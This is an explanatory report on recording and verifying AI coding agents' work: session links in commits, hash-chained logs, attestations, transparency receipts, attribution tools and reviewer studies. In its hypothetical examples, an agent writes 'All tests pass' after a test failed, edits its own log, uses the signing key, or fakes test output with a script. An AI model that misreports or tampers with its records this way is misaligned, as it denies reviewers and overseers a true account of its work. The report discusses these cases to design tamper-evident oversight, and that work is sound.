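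Session data can also be stored outside the commit message in *Git notes*, texts that Git keeps beside a commit and finds by the commit's identifier. spinellis.gr suggests using them to keep messages short. Adding a note doesn't change the commit, so any signature on the commit remains valid but doesn't cover the note. A squash merge creates a commit with a new identifier, so the old notes don't carry over unless a program copies them. Git AI (2026), a tool that uses notes to record which code came from AI, listed a fix in June to attach notes to the right commits after a squash merge.

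### The dispute over Claude Code's default links

Many developers first learned of Claude Code's links by finding them in their own history. The original complaint, joka-7's *Session URL appended to commit messages and PR descriptions by default*, is a request on the project's GitHub page to make the links opt-in. According to a Japanese summary by technews (2026), *Claude Code が commit と PR に勝手につける Session URL、必要なら自分で選ばせてほしい*, joka-7 objected that setup didn't mention the links and that they made a project's history look cluttered and unprofessional. The user proposed that Claude Code ask once, during setup, whether to include them. The user also suggested dropping the link and relying on the co-author trailer, so the objection wasn't to disclosing that Claude had helped.

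According to Cornelißen's *Claude Code schreibt Session-Links in Commits* (2026), an Anthropic employee replied on 17 August 2026 that the links appear only in web and Remote Control sessions and that users can switch them off. The request was then closed. On 28 August, a user answered that practically every session in recent versions was remote, and another agreed. The topic reached the front page of Hacker News that weekend. Enterprise DNA's *Claude Code's default commit-URL stamping draws a contentious HN thread* counted 170 comments to 137 points there, and took the high number of comments as a sign that people were arguing about the default.

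Both sides may be right about when the links appear. Claude Code has a separate setting for whether Remote Control starts automatically. If neither the user nor the organisation has set it, Claude Code uses its current default, which Cornelißen found was not documented. So a developer could be in a Remote Control session without having asked for one.

Cornelißen's own repositories suggest that this happens. He found 16 commits with `Claude-Session` trailers in one, four in another and none in a third. Nobody had knowingly turned the links on or noticed them. All of the affected repositories were private. Anyone can run the same check, which prints the identifiers of the last 50 commits and any session link in their trailers:

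```
git log --format="%H %(trailers:key=Claude-Session,valueonly)" -50
```

One user complained that the links almost certainly breach European data protection law, but Cornelißen points out that this was a GitHub comment, not a regulator's finding. His more concrete worry is that developers can't easily tell who can open a link, and one user had to create a second account to find out. Even a link that nobody else can open reveals that the developer used Claude Code, which could matter to a freelancer whose client restricts AI use. But the co-author trailer already reveals this by default, so removing only the session link wouldn't help the freelancer.

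The argument for session links is that they make changes traceable. Cornelißen concedes that a machine-readable trailer identifies agent-assisted changes more reliably than developers' voluntary notes. Even if only Ana can open a link, it helps her when she returns to the date parser after a year, and a colleague can ask her about that session. Neither benefit requires turning links on by default without telling users during setup. However, a default does include links to sessions that nobody expected to need again, which an opt-in setting would miss.

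This entry in a settings file turns off the link and leaves the co-author trailer in place:

```
{
  "attribution": {
    "sessionUrl": false
  }
}
```

The setting's effect depends on which file Ana puts it in. Cornelißen recommends the personal settings file, which covers all projects on one computer, and also the repository's own file for shared projects. A cloud session runs on a different computer, and Anthropic advises committing such settings to the repository when the session has only one. Technews reports a workaround from the original request, which is to set the commit attribution to an empty text. That may not be enough, because Anthropic's reference lists the session link under its own key. A hook that deletes the line is also unreliable, according to technews, because hooks don't always run in remote and cloud environments.

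The setting affects only new commits and pull requests. To remove links from existing commits, a team would have to rewrite the repository's history, and other people's existing copies and forks would still contain the links.

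## What would bind a commit to the prompts and tool outputs behind it?

A session link shows whatever its server returns when someone opens it. To tie a commit to one fixed log, the commit would need to include a digest of the log, and the log would need to identify the commit. The marks that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex add by default don't include such a digest, although Git already uses the kind of cryptography needed to compute one.

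### Building the link for Ana's commit

Suppose that Ana's harness writes each prompt, tool call and tool output to a log at the moment it happens. A shortened log of the leap-year fix might look like this:

```
 1  prompt       Fix the bug that rejects 29 February
 2  tool call    read dates.py
 3  tool output  (contents of dates.py)
 4  tool call    edit dates.py
 5  tool output  edit applied
 6  tool call    edit test_dates.py
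 7  tool output  edit applied
 8  tool call    run the tests
 9  tool output  41 passed, 1 failed
10  tool call    commit the change
11  recorder     files to commit: tree 7c1e0b52…
```

The harness has to write these entries, because a model summarising its own run could get the test result wrong. In this version of the story, one test failed and the model still wrote "All tests pass" in the commit message.

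The harness itself adds entry 11. Git can compute the tree's identifier from the staged files before the commit exists, so the log can already identify exactly which files the run produced.

The harness then computes a digest of the log so far. It could hash the whole file at once, but a *hash chain*, in which each digest includes the one before it, is more useful:

```
h1  = SHA-256( start value + SHA-256(entry 1) )
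h2  = SHA-256( h1  + SHA-256(entry 2) )
...
h11 = SHA-256( h10 + SHA-256(entry 11) )
```

The plus sign means joining two pieces of data. The last value, h11, depends on every entry and on their order. The harness can update the chain after each event without rereading the log, and can send each new value to another computer. Ana can withhold an entry, for instance if `dates.py` contained a password. She would give the reader only the digest of entry 3, and the reader could still compute h11. Short entries are easy to guess from their digests, so the harness should mix random data into each entry before hashing it.

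Next, the harness puts h11 into a trailer (the name and value here are invented) and passes the message to Git, which signs the commit:

```
Accept 29 February in invoice dates

The parser rejected this date in leap years. All tests pass.

Session-Log-Digest: sha256:5d0c91f3…
Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

Git prints the new commit's identifier, and the harness logs that output as entry 12. When the run ends, the harness uses a key of its own to sign an *attestation*, a statement about how something was produced that people keep beside the thing itself:

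```
commit:         3fa86b09…
tree:           7c1e0b52…
log at commit:  entries 1–11, digest 5d0c91f3…
final log:      entries 1–14, digest 9be204d7…
recorder:       Example Harness 4.2
```

The tree is there partly because a signed commit can have a second valid identifier, and both versions share one tree.

### Why the order matters

In practice, the separate statement can't be replaced by the simpler design of putting the commit's identifier in the log and the log's digest in the commit. The commit's identifier depends on its message, which would contain the log's digest, and that digest depends on everything in the log, including the commit's identifier. Someone would have to guess the identifier, compute the digest and the commit from that guess, and hope the result matched. With 160-bit identifiers, this would take about 2^160 attempts, or 1.5 × 10^48.

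The harness therefore closes one part of the log before the commit and names the commit afterwards. The same problem arises if the model types the trailer into its commit command, because the command is itself a log entry and would have to contain its own digest. A harness or hook can avoid this by adding the trailer after logging the command, which also means the model doesn't have to copy 64 characters correctly.

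The digest also has to go in before signing, because adding a trailer to a signed commit invalidates the signature.

### Changing one test result

Suppose that a colleague asks about the failing test, and someone edits entry 9 of the stored log to hide it. The chain changes from that point on:

| Entry 9 | h9 | h10 | h11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 passed, 1 failed | a41e… | 07bc… | 5d0c… |
| 42 passed | e93d… | c258… | 18f6… |

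A reader who recomputes the chain from the edited log gets 18f6…, while the signed commit contains 5d0c…. The mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but the reader needs the intermediate values to tell which entry they changed.

Other changes show up elsewhere:

| Change | What a reader would find |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the trailer into a commit with different files | The tree in the log differs from the commit's tree |
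| Someone copies it into a commit with the same files but another author | No attestation names that commit |
| Ana edits the parser after the run and amends the commit | The new tree differs from the one in the log |
| A maintainer squashes the pull request | The attestation names a commit that is no longer on the main branch |

Squashing is legitimate, so a project that squashes commits would need another attestation stating which commits the new one replaced. The hosting platform is best placed to sign it, since it creates the new commit.

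Ana can defeat part of the scheme because she holds the key that signs her commits. Before pushing, she could edit the log, put the new digest in the commit message and sign again. She would also need a new attestation, so the harness's key should be somewhere she can't use it freely. After she pushes, her colleagues have the old commit's identifier and could notice the replacement.

### Recording which lines came from which run

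Two existing projects record which lines an agent wrote and point from those lines to a conversation. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification, published in January by the company behind the Cursor coding agent. It defines a common format that any tool can write. A record of Ana's fix might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "<random identifier>",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
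  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "<commit identifier>" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "dates.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "<address of the conversation>",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "<provider/model>" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 42,
        "end_line": 45,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

To trace a line's origin, a reader would use Git's blame command to identify the commit that last changed it, then find the range containing the line in that commit's record. The range's contributor can be human, AI, mixed or unknown, and one file can have ranges from several conversations and models. A co-author trailer is less precise because it covers the whole commit.

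The format's link to a run is no stronger than a session link, because the conversation's address is optional and the format has no digest of the conversation. The `content_hash` covers the lines of code, so that software can find them after they move to another place or file. Cursor's examples compute it with MurmurHash3, which is fast and good enough for that purpose but offers no protection against deliberate forgery. The eight-character hash has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer could find other text with the same hash.

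The format has no signature field either. A vendor could put a signature in the free-form `metadata` field, but other tools wouldn't be built to check it. Even the commit's identifier is optional. The shortest example in the specification records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file at a certain time.

Agent Trace also doesn't specify where tools should store the records or what should happen to them after a rebase. For Jujutsu, another version control system, Cursor recommends an identifier that stays the same when someone amends or rebases a change. This keeps the record attached, but the identifier no longer fixes the content, because it can later refer to different code. The specification is still at version 0.1.0, and its schema doesn't match Cursor's own examples. The schema accepts version numbers with two parts, while the examples have three, so a strict checker would reject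 the examples.

Git AI, the note-keeping tool mentioned earlier, is a working program that resolves both questions Agent Trace leaves open. It registers hooks with each supported agent. After every tool call that edits a file or runs a shell command, the hook compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. If Ana edits the file between two tool calls, Git AI marks those lines as hers. When someone commits, Git AI combines these marks into a Git note that lists the line ranges from each session, with the agent, the model, the human author and an address for the full conversation.

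The recording happens during editing, so it doesn't matter who types the commit command. Claude Code's trailer, by contrast, is missing when Ana commits the agent's work by hand. A later version, described in Git AI's *Changelog*, links each line to the tool call that produced it, which helps most with long runs that cover several changes.

A rebase would normally leave the notes behind on the old commits, so Git AI rebuilds them. As Git AI describes the process, it saves the original branch's line attributions, then matches the lines in each new commit, in order, to their earlier authors. For a squash, it merges the attributions of all the old commits into one note. It does this in the background and usually finishes 5 to 100 milliseconds after the Git command. Renaming files with `git mv` and some tools for rewriting history are known gaps.

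This makes the notes durable, but Git AI's documentation describes no signature on them and no digest of the session. Anyone with permission to push notes could reassign Ana's lines to the agent or the reverse. Signing the notes would help only partly, because the program has to write a new note after every rebase, and the new signature would cover the program's reconstruction of who wrote what. A competing tool, agentdiff, signs its line records with Ed25519 keys, which would expose later edits to them. Its description covers which agent and model wrote a line, but not the test output behind it.

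### A common format for the log itself

The closest thing to the harness log in Ana's example comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, February 2026) proposes a format for the complete record of a run, so that logs from different vendors' agents could share one structure.

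A record must have a session identifier, the model and its provider, and an ordered list of entries. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning, or a system event such as a change of permissions. A shared identifier can connect each tool call to its result, and a result can include an error flag. With these, a program could find the failed test run in Ana's log without parsing the test tool's output.

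The record can also include line attributions. Their structure is almost the same as in Agent Trace, but the default hash is SHA-256, which is stronger than Agent Trace's default. Birkholz and colleagues had not yet tried the line attributions on real sessions.

Signing is optional. A tool can store a plain record or wrap it in COSE_Sign1, a standard envelope for data with a single signature. The draft allows signing only after the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, and a commit would be a natural checkpoint. The signature covers the record and the envelope's protected header, but not the unprotected header, which contains a summary with the session identifier, the vendor, the start time and optionally a digest of the record. Someone could therefore change the session identifier in the summary without invalidating the signature. A careful reader would use the summary to find records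 and rely only on what is inside them.

Like the design for Ana's commit, the draft provides a log and a signature, but it links the record and the commit in only one direction. The record has a field for a commit identifier, but the draft adds nothing to the commit. Someone starting from the commit would need another way to find the record and would have no digest to compare it with.

The field is also ambiguous. The draft defines it as the commit "at session time", which for Ana's run could mean the parent commit, where the agent started, or the commit it made. The parent is more useful for reproducing the run, but the record needs the new commit to prove where the fix came from. A tool could record both, since the format allows extra fields, but other tools might not recognise them.

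No IETF working group has adopted the draft. In March 2026, Birkholz and colleagues requested a new working group for it at the session that sorts new proposals. Their second choice was the vCon group, which is standardising a file format for recorded conversations such as customer service calls. Separately, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a meeting about forming a group for auditing agents. The IETF page for that request lists the conversation records among the possible solutions. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

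The vCon group discussed the format on 22 July. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Jonathan Rosenberg strongly supported the work but argued that reasoning and tool calls apply to human staff too, since a person in a call centre also fills in forms. The group agreed to explore how to integrate the format but did not adopt the draft. The draft expired on 29 August, as such documents do after six months, and apparently no new version has replaced it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) continue related work in a broader proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which they updated in September. It is also an individual draft that no working group has adopted.

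### What a transparency log adds

A signature doesn't stop the signer from signing a second version of the same log. Ana's employer could sign one log of the leap-year run for its own files and a cleaner one for an auditor, and both signatures would be valid. The employer also chooses the dates in the log, so it could write the second version a year later and backdate it.

A *transparency log*, such as the Rekor log that Gitsign uses, is a list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and someone other than the signer usually runs it. Ana's harness would submit its attestation to the log and get back a *receipt*, a signed proof that the attestation is in the list.

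The receipt can be short even if the list is long. The service hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the *root*, remains. For four entries the calculation is:

```
h12  = H( h1 + h2 )
h34  = H( h3 + h4 )
root = H( h12 + h34 )
```

If Ana's attestation is the third entry, her receipt contains h4, h12 and the service's signature on the root. A reader hashes the attestation to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12 to get the root. If the service's signature is valid for this root, the attestation was in the list when the service signed. For a list of about a million entries, the receipt would need only 20 such digests. A second kind of proof shows that a newer root still includes everything under an older one, so anyone who has kept the older root can detect whether the operator has removed an entry it covered.

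The IETF has standardised much of this. According to IETF slides (2026), receipts became a standard, RFC 9942, on 30 June 2026. RFC 9943 describes the surrounding system, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). RFC 9995, from 13 July, lets a signer sign only a digest and keep the data elsewhere, which suits session logs because they are large and often confidential. The interface for submitting statements and fetching receipts had also passed its final review.

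If Ana's log had a receipt, any second version of the log would have either a later entry in the list or no entry. If she deleted the session, the receipt would still prove that a log with a certain digest once existed, so others would at least know it was missing. However, the service doesn't check whether the log is accurate and will issue a receipt for a false one.

All of these checks need everyone to compute digests from exactly the same bytes. If two programs write the same record with its fields in a different order, the digests will differ. In July, Steven Mih of Action State Group told the SCITT group about a test in which seven parties exchanged signed records, mostly of agents' actions. Each party had its own rules for turning a record into bytes, and one had learned "the hard way" to hash an identifier's raw bytes instead of the characters that represent them. Mih proposed a common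 set of rules. At the same meeting, the group's chairs asked whether it should take on new work of this kind or wind down after finishing its current documents.

Here is how the proposals compare with the design for Ana's commit:

| Proposal | Who records | Data hashed | Who signs | Where the record lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for Ana's commit | The harness | The log up to the commit | Ana signs the commit, the harness signs the attestation | Digest in the commit, log and attestation outside it |
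| Agent Trace | The coding tool | The attributed lines of code, optionally | Nobody | Each tool decides |
| Git AI | Git AI, through hooks on the agent's tool calls | No digest of the session described | Nobody, according to its documentation | Line records in Git notes or on a server, sessions outside Git |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | A recording tool, which the record can name | The whole record, if someone signs it | Whoever holds the recording tool's key, optionally | Outside the commit, at a place of the user's choice |
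| Transparency receipt | The transparency service | The signed statement | The service | In the service's list, with a receipt for the submitter |

Agent Trace and Git AI were built to answer questions about authorship and productivity, so they shouldn't be faulted for lacking a session digest and a signature. A harness could today write its log in the IETF format, put the digest in a trailer and register the attestation with a transparency service, but none of these projects describes doing all three.

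### Missing entries

A reader can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete, even with every digest and signature in place. A reader can detect from the chain that an entry was removed only if the harness had already logged it and sent the digest somewhere. Birkholz and colleagues state that nobody can detect changes made before signing.

Entries can go missing by accident. Git AI lists several agent updates that changed the names or format of tools: Copilot's command-line tool adopted new names, Codex's desktop version added a prefix to its own, and Cursor introduced a new tool for edits. Each time, Git AI stopped recognising some of the agent's edits and gave no warning, and a signature on the incomplete records would still have been valid.

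A reader can check the logged file changes by starting from the parent commit, applying every edit in the log and comparing the resulting tree with the one in Ana's commit. If the two trees differ, something changed the files without leaving an entry. This test works only if the harness also records what shell commands did to the files, for example by taking a snapshot before and after each command, as Cursor suggests for scripts that generate code.

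The test can't detect a missing input that leaves no trace in the files. The replay would still succeed if the harness failed to log a web page that influenced the agent's fix, or its own instructions to the model. At the July vCon meeting, Ben Curtis asked whether records should include those instructions and the list of available tools, because the conversation alone may not show what someone intended the agent to do.

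A complete log of one run also doesn't show how many other runs there were. Ana could start the agent ten times, discard nine logs in which the tests failed, and sign the tenth. To detect this, an auditor would need the harness to register every run when it starts.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

On Ana's laptop, the harness runs under her account, and the agent's shell commands normally do too, unless a sandbox restricts them. The agent could therefore change entry 9 in the log file before the harness computes the digest, or use the signing key if it is in a file that Ana can read. Birkholz and colleagues warn that "an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries". Their format names the recording tool separately from the agent so that a reader can decide whether to trust the tool, but naming it doesn't isolate it from the agent.

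Sending each value of the hash chain to another computer limits how much of the record an agent can falsify. An agent that took control of the recorder at entry 8 could falsify what followed, but it couldn't change the first seven entries without causing a mismatch with the values already sent. A cloud service can go further by running the recorder on a different machine from the agent's shell. The reader then has to trust the service's operator instead of Ana's laptop.

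A security chip in the computer can provide some evidence about the recorder by signing a report of which software was running. This would help to show that nobody had replaced the harness with a modified one. The log can be valid even if this evidence fails, and the reverse is also possible. Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute presented such a case to the SCITT group. The record and its receipt were valid, but the chip's report did not include the fresh random number that the checker had sent, so the report might have been an old one. Sokolov concluded that the record should stay verified, but that the checker should reject the claim that a trusted machine had produced it.

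A recorder that the agent can't alter can still log misleading output. If the agent replaced the test command with a script that prints "42 passed", the harness would log that line. The edit that created the script should appear a few entries earlier, but someone would have to read the log to find it.

### Whether the tests were any good

Suppose instead that entry 9 truthfully recorded that all 42 tests passed. Ana's agent edited the test file as well as the parser. If its new test checks only that the program accepts 29 February 2028, a parser that accepts 29 February in every year would pass, and so would one that treats 1900 as a leap year. The bug would remain even though the log proved that the tests ran and passed.

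Rerunning the tests gives better evidence of their results than a signed log does. The commit fixes the exact files, so anyone with a similar environment can run the tests again and add a case for 1900, without having to trust the recorder. The log matters more for the prompt, the web pages as they were that day, and the model's choices, which nobody can reproduce.

### Storage, privacy and dependence on a vendor

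The digest in the commit is less than a hundred bytes, but the log behind it can be large because it includes every file that the agent read. A team whose agents produced 50 logs a day at 2 megabytes each would collect about 36 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. It is harder to keep every byte unchanged for as long as the code is in use, through changes of software and supplier. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, but many programs are used for much longer, and once a log is lost, the trailer proves only that the log existed.

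Busy repositories can also lose updates to the notes. Git AI found that this happens when a project adds about 1,000 commits an hour, because developers' computers try to update the same set of notes at once. It now offers a separate server for the notes, which solves the problem but means they are no longer copied with the repository.

The privacy risk is more serious. Tool outputs can contain passwords, customers' data and confidential files, and prompts can reveal what an employee was struggling with. Even the metadata discloses folder names and working hours. Birkholz and colleagues want recording tools to offer automatic redaction, but a log redacted after hashing no longer matches the commit. The harness would have to remove secrets before computing the digest, or hash entries separately as in Ana's chain. Slides on the IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* format similarly suggest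 storing each tool call separately when someone may later need to remove part of the record.

Restricting access to the log protects the developer but makes the log harder for others to check. On Git AI's own platform, only the person who created a session can read its full transcript. That rule is reasonable for employees' privacy, but a reviewer of Ana's pull request couldn't check entry 9 without asking her. Even Ana may be unable to read some of the record, because certain model providers encrypt the model's reasoning, and an auditor would need their cooperation to read it.

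Whoever runs the recorder gains considerable influence over what others can verify. Git AI began as an independent tool for many vendors' agents. In September 2026, Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* reported that OpenAI had hired its founders to help measure the effect of AI-written code, and Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* now describes the project as part of OpenAI. On 4 November, OpenAI announced that it would also buy Pierre, the company behind Code Storage. 吕's *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* (2026) describes Code Storage as Git hosting for AI agents and names as rivals Cursor and Entire, a company founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke.

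OpenAI could soon supply the agent that writes a change, the tool that records how it did so and the server that stores both. There is no sign that OpenAI has misused this position, and Git AI's program remains open source and works without an account. But if OpenAI also held the signing key, a signed log of Codex's work would be OpenAI's own statement about its product. A customer could rely less on OpenAI by running the recorder itself and registering the attestations with one or more outside transparency services. In the tests before the July meeting, Mih and Amaury Chamayou of Microsoft registered a single signed statement with two independent services, and both receipts passed the check.

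## How do reviewers use attribution and session links?

Reviewers can use the marks on an agent's work for at least five purposes, which need different marks:

| Purpose | Mark it needs |
|---|---|
| Deciding how closely to look | The agent's name on the author line, in a trailer or on a bot account |
| Understanding why a line is there | A session link, or a record that connects the line to a step in the log |
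| Checking that a claimed test really ran | A session log that includes tool outputs |
| Choosing who may approve | The account that opened the pull request, and the name of whoever directed the agent |
| Tracing a fault after release | A mark inside the commit, and ideally a log that still exists |

GitHub says Copilot's session links are meant to help people understand a change during review and trace it later for an audit. There is little evidence on whether reviewers use the links this way, because most studies have looked at labels rather than session logs.

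### Deciding how closely to look

A reviewer with ten pull requests to read might spend longer on the ones that name an agent. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, looked for signs of this in 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025. Kraishan searched commit messages for the names of AI tools and related phrases, then sorted the commits by their wording:

| Type of message | Example | Share of commits |
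|---|---|---|
| Credits an AI tool with the work | "generated by Copilot" | 29.5% |
| Acknowledges help | "ChatGPT helped" | 1.0% |
| Only mentions a tool | "Adding Copilot support" | 64.8% |
| No recognised AI term | | 4.8% |

Kraishan presents the 95.2% of commits that mention AI as evidence of widespread use, but collected the sample by searching for AI terms. Many of the commits that only mention a tool may contain no AI-written code, since a developer can add Copilot support to a program by hand.

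Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it with the work, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Kraishan explains the gap by the different cultures around the tools and by developers managing how others see them. Default settings may explain much of it, because Claude Code adds the credit unless the user turns it off. These defaults could also help explain why explicit credit rose from 6.0% of AI-related commits in July 2025 to 58.9% in September. Kraishan lists growing use of Claude among the likely causes of that rise.

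Kraishan compared responses to 311 pull requests that credited an AI tool and 2,897 that only mentioned one. The first group had slightly more comments (3.68 on average, against 3.05), and a larger share of them contained questions (38.4% against 31.2%). Both differences were small compared with the variation between pull requests. The number of reviews didn't differ significantly, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups.

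The two groups probably contained different kinds of changes, so the credit may not have caused the extra questions. The sample is also unclear. Kraishan describes limiting the study to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), but 92.8% of the commits came from projects with fewer.

Reviewers themselves describe a much larger difference. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and ones written mainly by AI. Almost two thirds (64.9%) had less initial trust in the AI's work. They also described reviewing it differently:

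| Answer | Human's pull request | AI's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve mainly once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Want a summary of which parts are AI-generated | 11.7% | 35.6% |

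Respondents said they ran tests more often for AI-written changes but were less willing to approve on the strength of tests alone. That reluctance is reasonable if the agent also wrote the tests, as it did for the leap-year fix. But the survey recorded what people believe they do, and the questions about human work always came first, which may have encouraged contrasting answers.

Experiments can separate the effect of a label from the quality of the code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, either correct or wrong, that was labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. In an earlier experiment, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 37 students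 accepted fewer pull requests labelled as machine-written. The difference was small, and the supposed author was an automated repair tool that predated coding agents.

A label may matter more when people are looking for bugs. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 participants from a university community three Java programs containing faulty code by Copilot. They told half of them where the code came from. That group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, but reported a higher mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 didn't realise an AI had written the code.

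These results don't necessarily conflict. Tang's participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair faults, so a warning could make them search harder, while Singh's had to judge a single suggestion. Neither experiment tested a co-author trailer on a real pull request. Even if the trailer on Ana's commit made a colleague read more carefully, the colleague wouldn't know from it to check the year 1900.

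### Understanding why a line is there

Suppose a colleague notices that Ana's parser now accepts 29 February without a year and wonders whether she wanted that. The colleague can't tell from the agent's name, but might be able to tell from Ana's prompt or the step in the log where the agent made that edit.

In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, participants disagreed about whether seeing the conversation with the AI would affect their code reviews. They agreed more about their own programming, where they wanted to track the AI's edits so they could check them. One participant wanted a tool to show which sections were AI-generated and which prompts had produced them.

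The nearest precedent for session links is the ChatGPT conversations that developers shared on GitHub in 2023 and 2024. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) found 43.4% of the shared links in code and 32.3% in commits, with sharing at its peak in August 2023. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (Silva, Dantas and Maia, 2025) examined 155 links from 139 merged pull requests. Authors and reviewers often asked ChatGPT to review code or write a specific piece of it, and also asked for technical explanations and better wording. Conversations that produced code generally took more turns.

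These studies show what people asked ChatGPT, but not whether colleagues read the answers. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Hao and Tian analysed how other developers reacted to pull request comments that linked to ChatGPT conversations. Those reactions are some evidence of reading, but they may miss developers who opened a link, were satisfied and didn't reply.

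Shared ChatGPT links are also an imperfect precedent because people chose which conversations to share. Those conversations were mostly short, and developers usually described what they linked to. Copilot and Claude Code add session links automatically, and a linked log can cover hours of work.

An agent's explanation of its code may also be wrong. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. A coding agent had to add a way to keep the valid parts of an input when other parts failed to convert. It wrote in its log that the new code would still use any custom conversion functions that developers had registered. A second agent, acting as reviewer, tested this with a custom function that always returned 999. The new code ignored the function and returned 1.

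A reviewer who had accepted the explanation would have missed the bug. But the explanation showed what to test, which would have been harder to work out from the changed code alone.

### Checking that the tests ran

The description of Ana's pull request says "All tests pass". Suppose this time that the project has 42 tests and that the session log ends like this:

```
14  tool call    edit dates.py
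15  tool output  edit applied
16  tool call    pytest tests/test_dates.py
17  tool output  6 passed
18  tool call    edit dates.py
19  tool output  edit applied
20  tool call    git commit
```

A reviewer can check the claim by working backwards from the commit:

1. Find the last test command before the commit. Here it is entry 16, and searching the log for `pytest` would find it quickly.
2. Check what the command covers. It names one file, so it didn't run the project's other 36 tests.
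3. Read the output in entry 17. It reports six passes and no failures, so those six tests did pass.
4. Look for edits between the test and the commit. Entry 18 changed the parser again, so the agent never tested the version it committed.

The claim is therefore unsupported, although it may be true. The reviewer should ask for a full test run on the committed version, or do one. Many projects run their tests automatically on every pull request, so the log is more useful for checks that the project doesn't repeat, such as a speed measurement or a trial with a customer's data.

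The agent's messages can't replace the test output. After entry 17, the agent could accurately have written "the date tests pass", but this could easily have become "all tests pass" in the pull request. One practitioner surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wrote that they trusted only code, not evidence generated by a language model, because the models tend to be too optimistic. That objection applies less to recorded test output.

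### Does reading the log reveal more faults?

Nobody appears to have published data on how often human reviewers open session links, or on whether those who do catch more faults. Luo and colleagues measured the effect on faults caught, but with AI agents as the reviewers. They had first looked at public projects with recorded agent sessions, but found few comments from human reviewers.

Three combinations of model and harness each attempted 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 changes with complete logs. A language model then compared each change with a reference solution and listed the problems a reviewer should raise, 882 in all. To check this method, the researchers applied it to 100 older pull requests by people, where it recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments.

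The reviewing agents could always see the change and the rest of the code. The researchers varied what else they received and how they used it:

| Information from the log | Share of the known problems found |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| The whole log | 25.9% |
| The whole log, read after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| The whole log, with the reviewer first selecting what seems useful | 27.8% |
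| Only the user's request and the agent's messages | 29.0% |
| The whole log, first turned into questions that cite its entries | 30.4% |

Access to the whole log helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. For code written by GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewers found slightly fewer problems when they had the log. The gain was modest probably because the log was so long that reviewers retrieved only about 10% of its text. A busy person might well read less.

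Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the user's request rather than how the agent worked. The log included that request, and reviewers without the log weren't given a task description. A pull request that clearly described what the user wanted might therefore provide some of the same benefit. The study also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so it can't show whether reviewers with the log also raised more false alarms.

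Turning the log into questions worked best for serious faults. It raised the share found from 22.9% to 40.4% among 51 problems that explained why a change failed its task's tests. It was also the most expensive method, typically costing $1.13 to $2.06 per review, compared with $0.45 to $0.60 using only the request and messages, and $0.36 to $0.56 without the log.

In one example, an agent working on FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, had to add a setting that groups of web addresses could inherit from one another. The log showed a failed test about which group's setting should apply, then a repair, then 11 passing tests. This led the reviewing agent to test the repair on groups inside other groups, which produced an error. The tests in the log had passed, but none covered this case.

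Summaries like these are the main way to deal with long logs. They are easier to trust when each statement cites an entry that the reader can open, as nearly all of the questions in this study did. Without such references, a language model's summary is one more explanation that may be wrong. A short version can also leave out what a particular reviewer needs. The version with only the request and messages was effective and required few resources, but it omits tool outputs, so reviewers couldn't use it to check Ana's test claim.

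Search works well when the reviewer knows what to look for, such as a test command or a file name. For a question about a particular line, jumping to the step that wrote it would be quicker. Git AI's newer records make this possible in principle by connecting each line to a tool call. The reviewer still needs permission to read the session, which for a Claude Code link may mean asking Ana to share it. She could paste the test output into the pull request instead, but she could edit it first.

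Even a good summary of the log shouldn't replace reading the code. In every combination that Luo and colleagues tested, reviewers who had only the code found some problems that reviewers using the questions missed. For example, with code by GPT-5.5 reviewed in Codex, reviewers found 71 problems with both methods, 58 only with the questions, and 28 only with the code alone.

### Choosing who may approve

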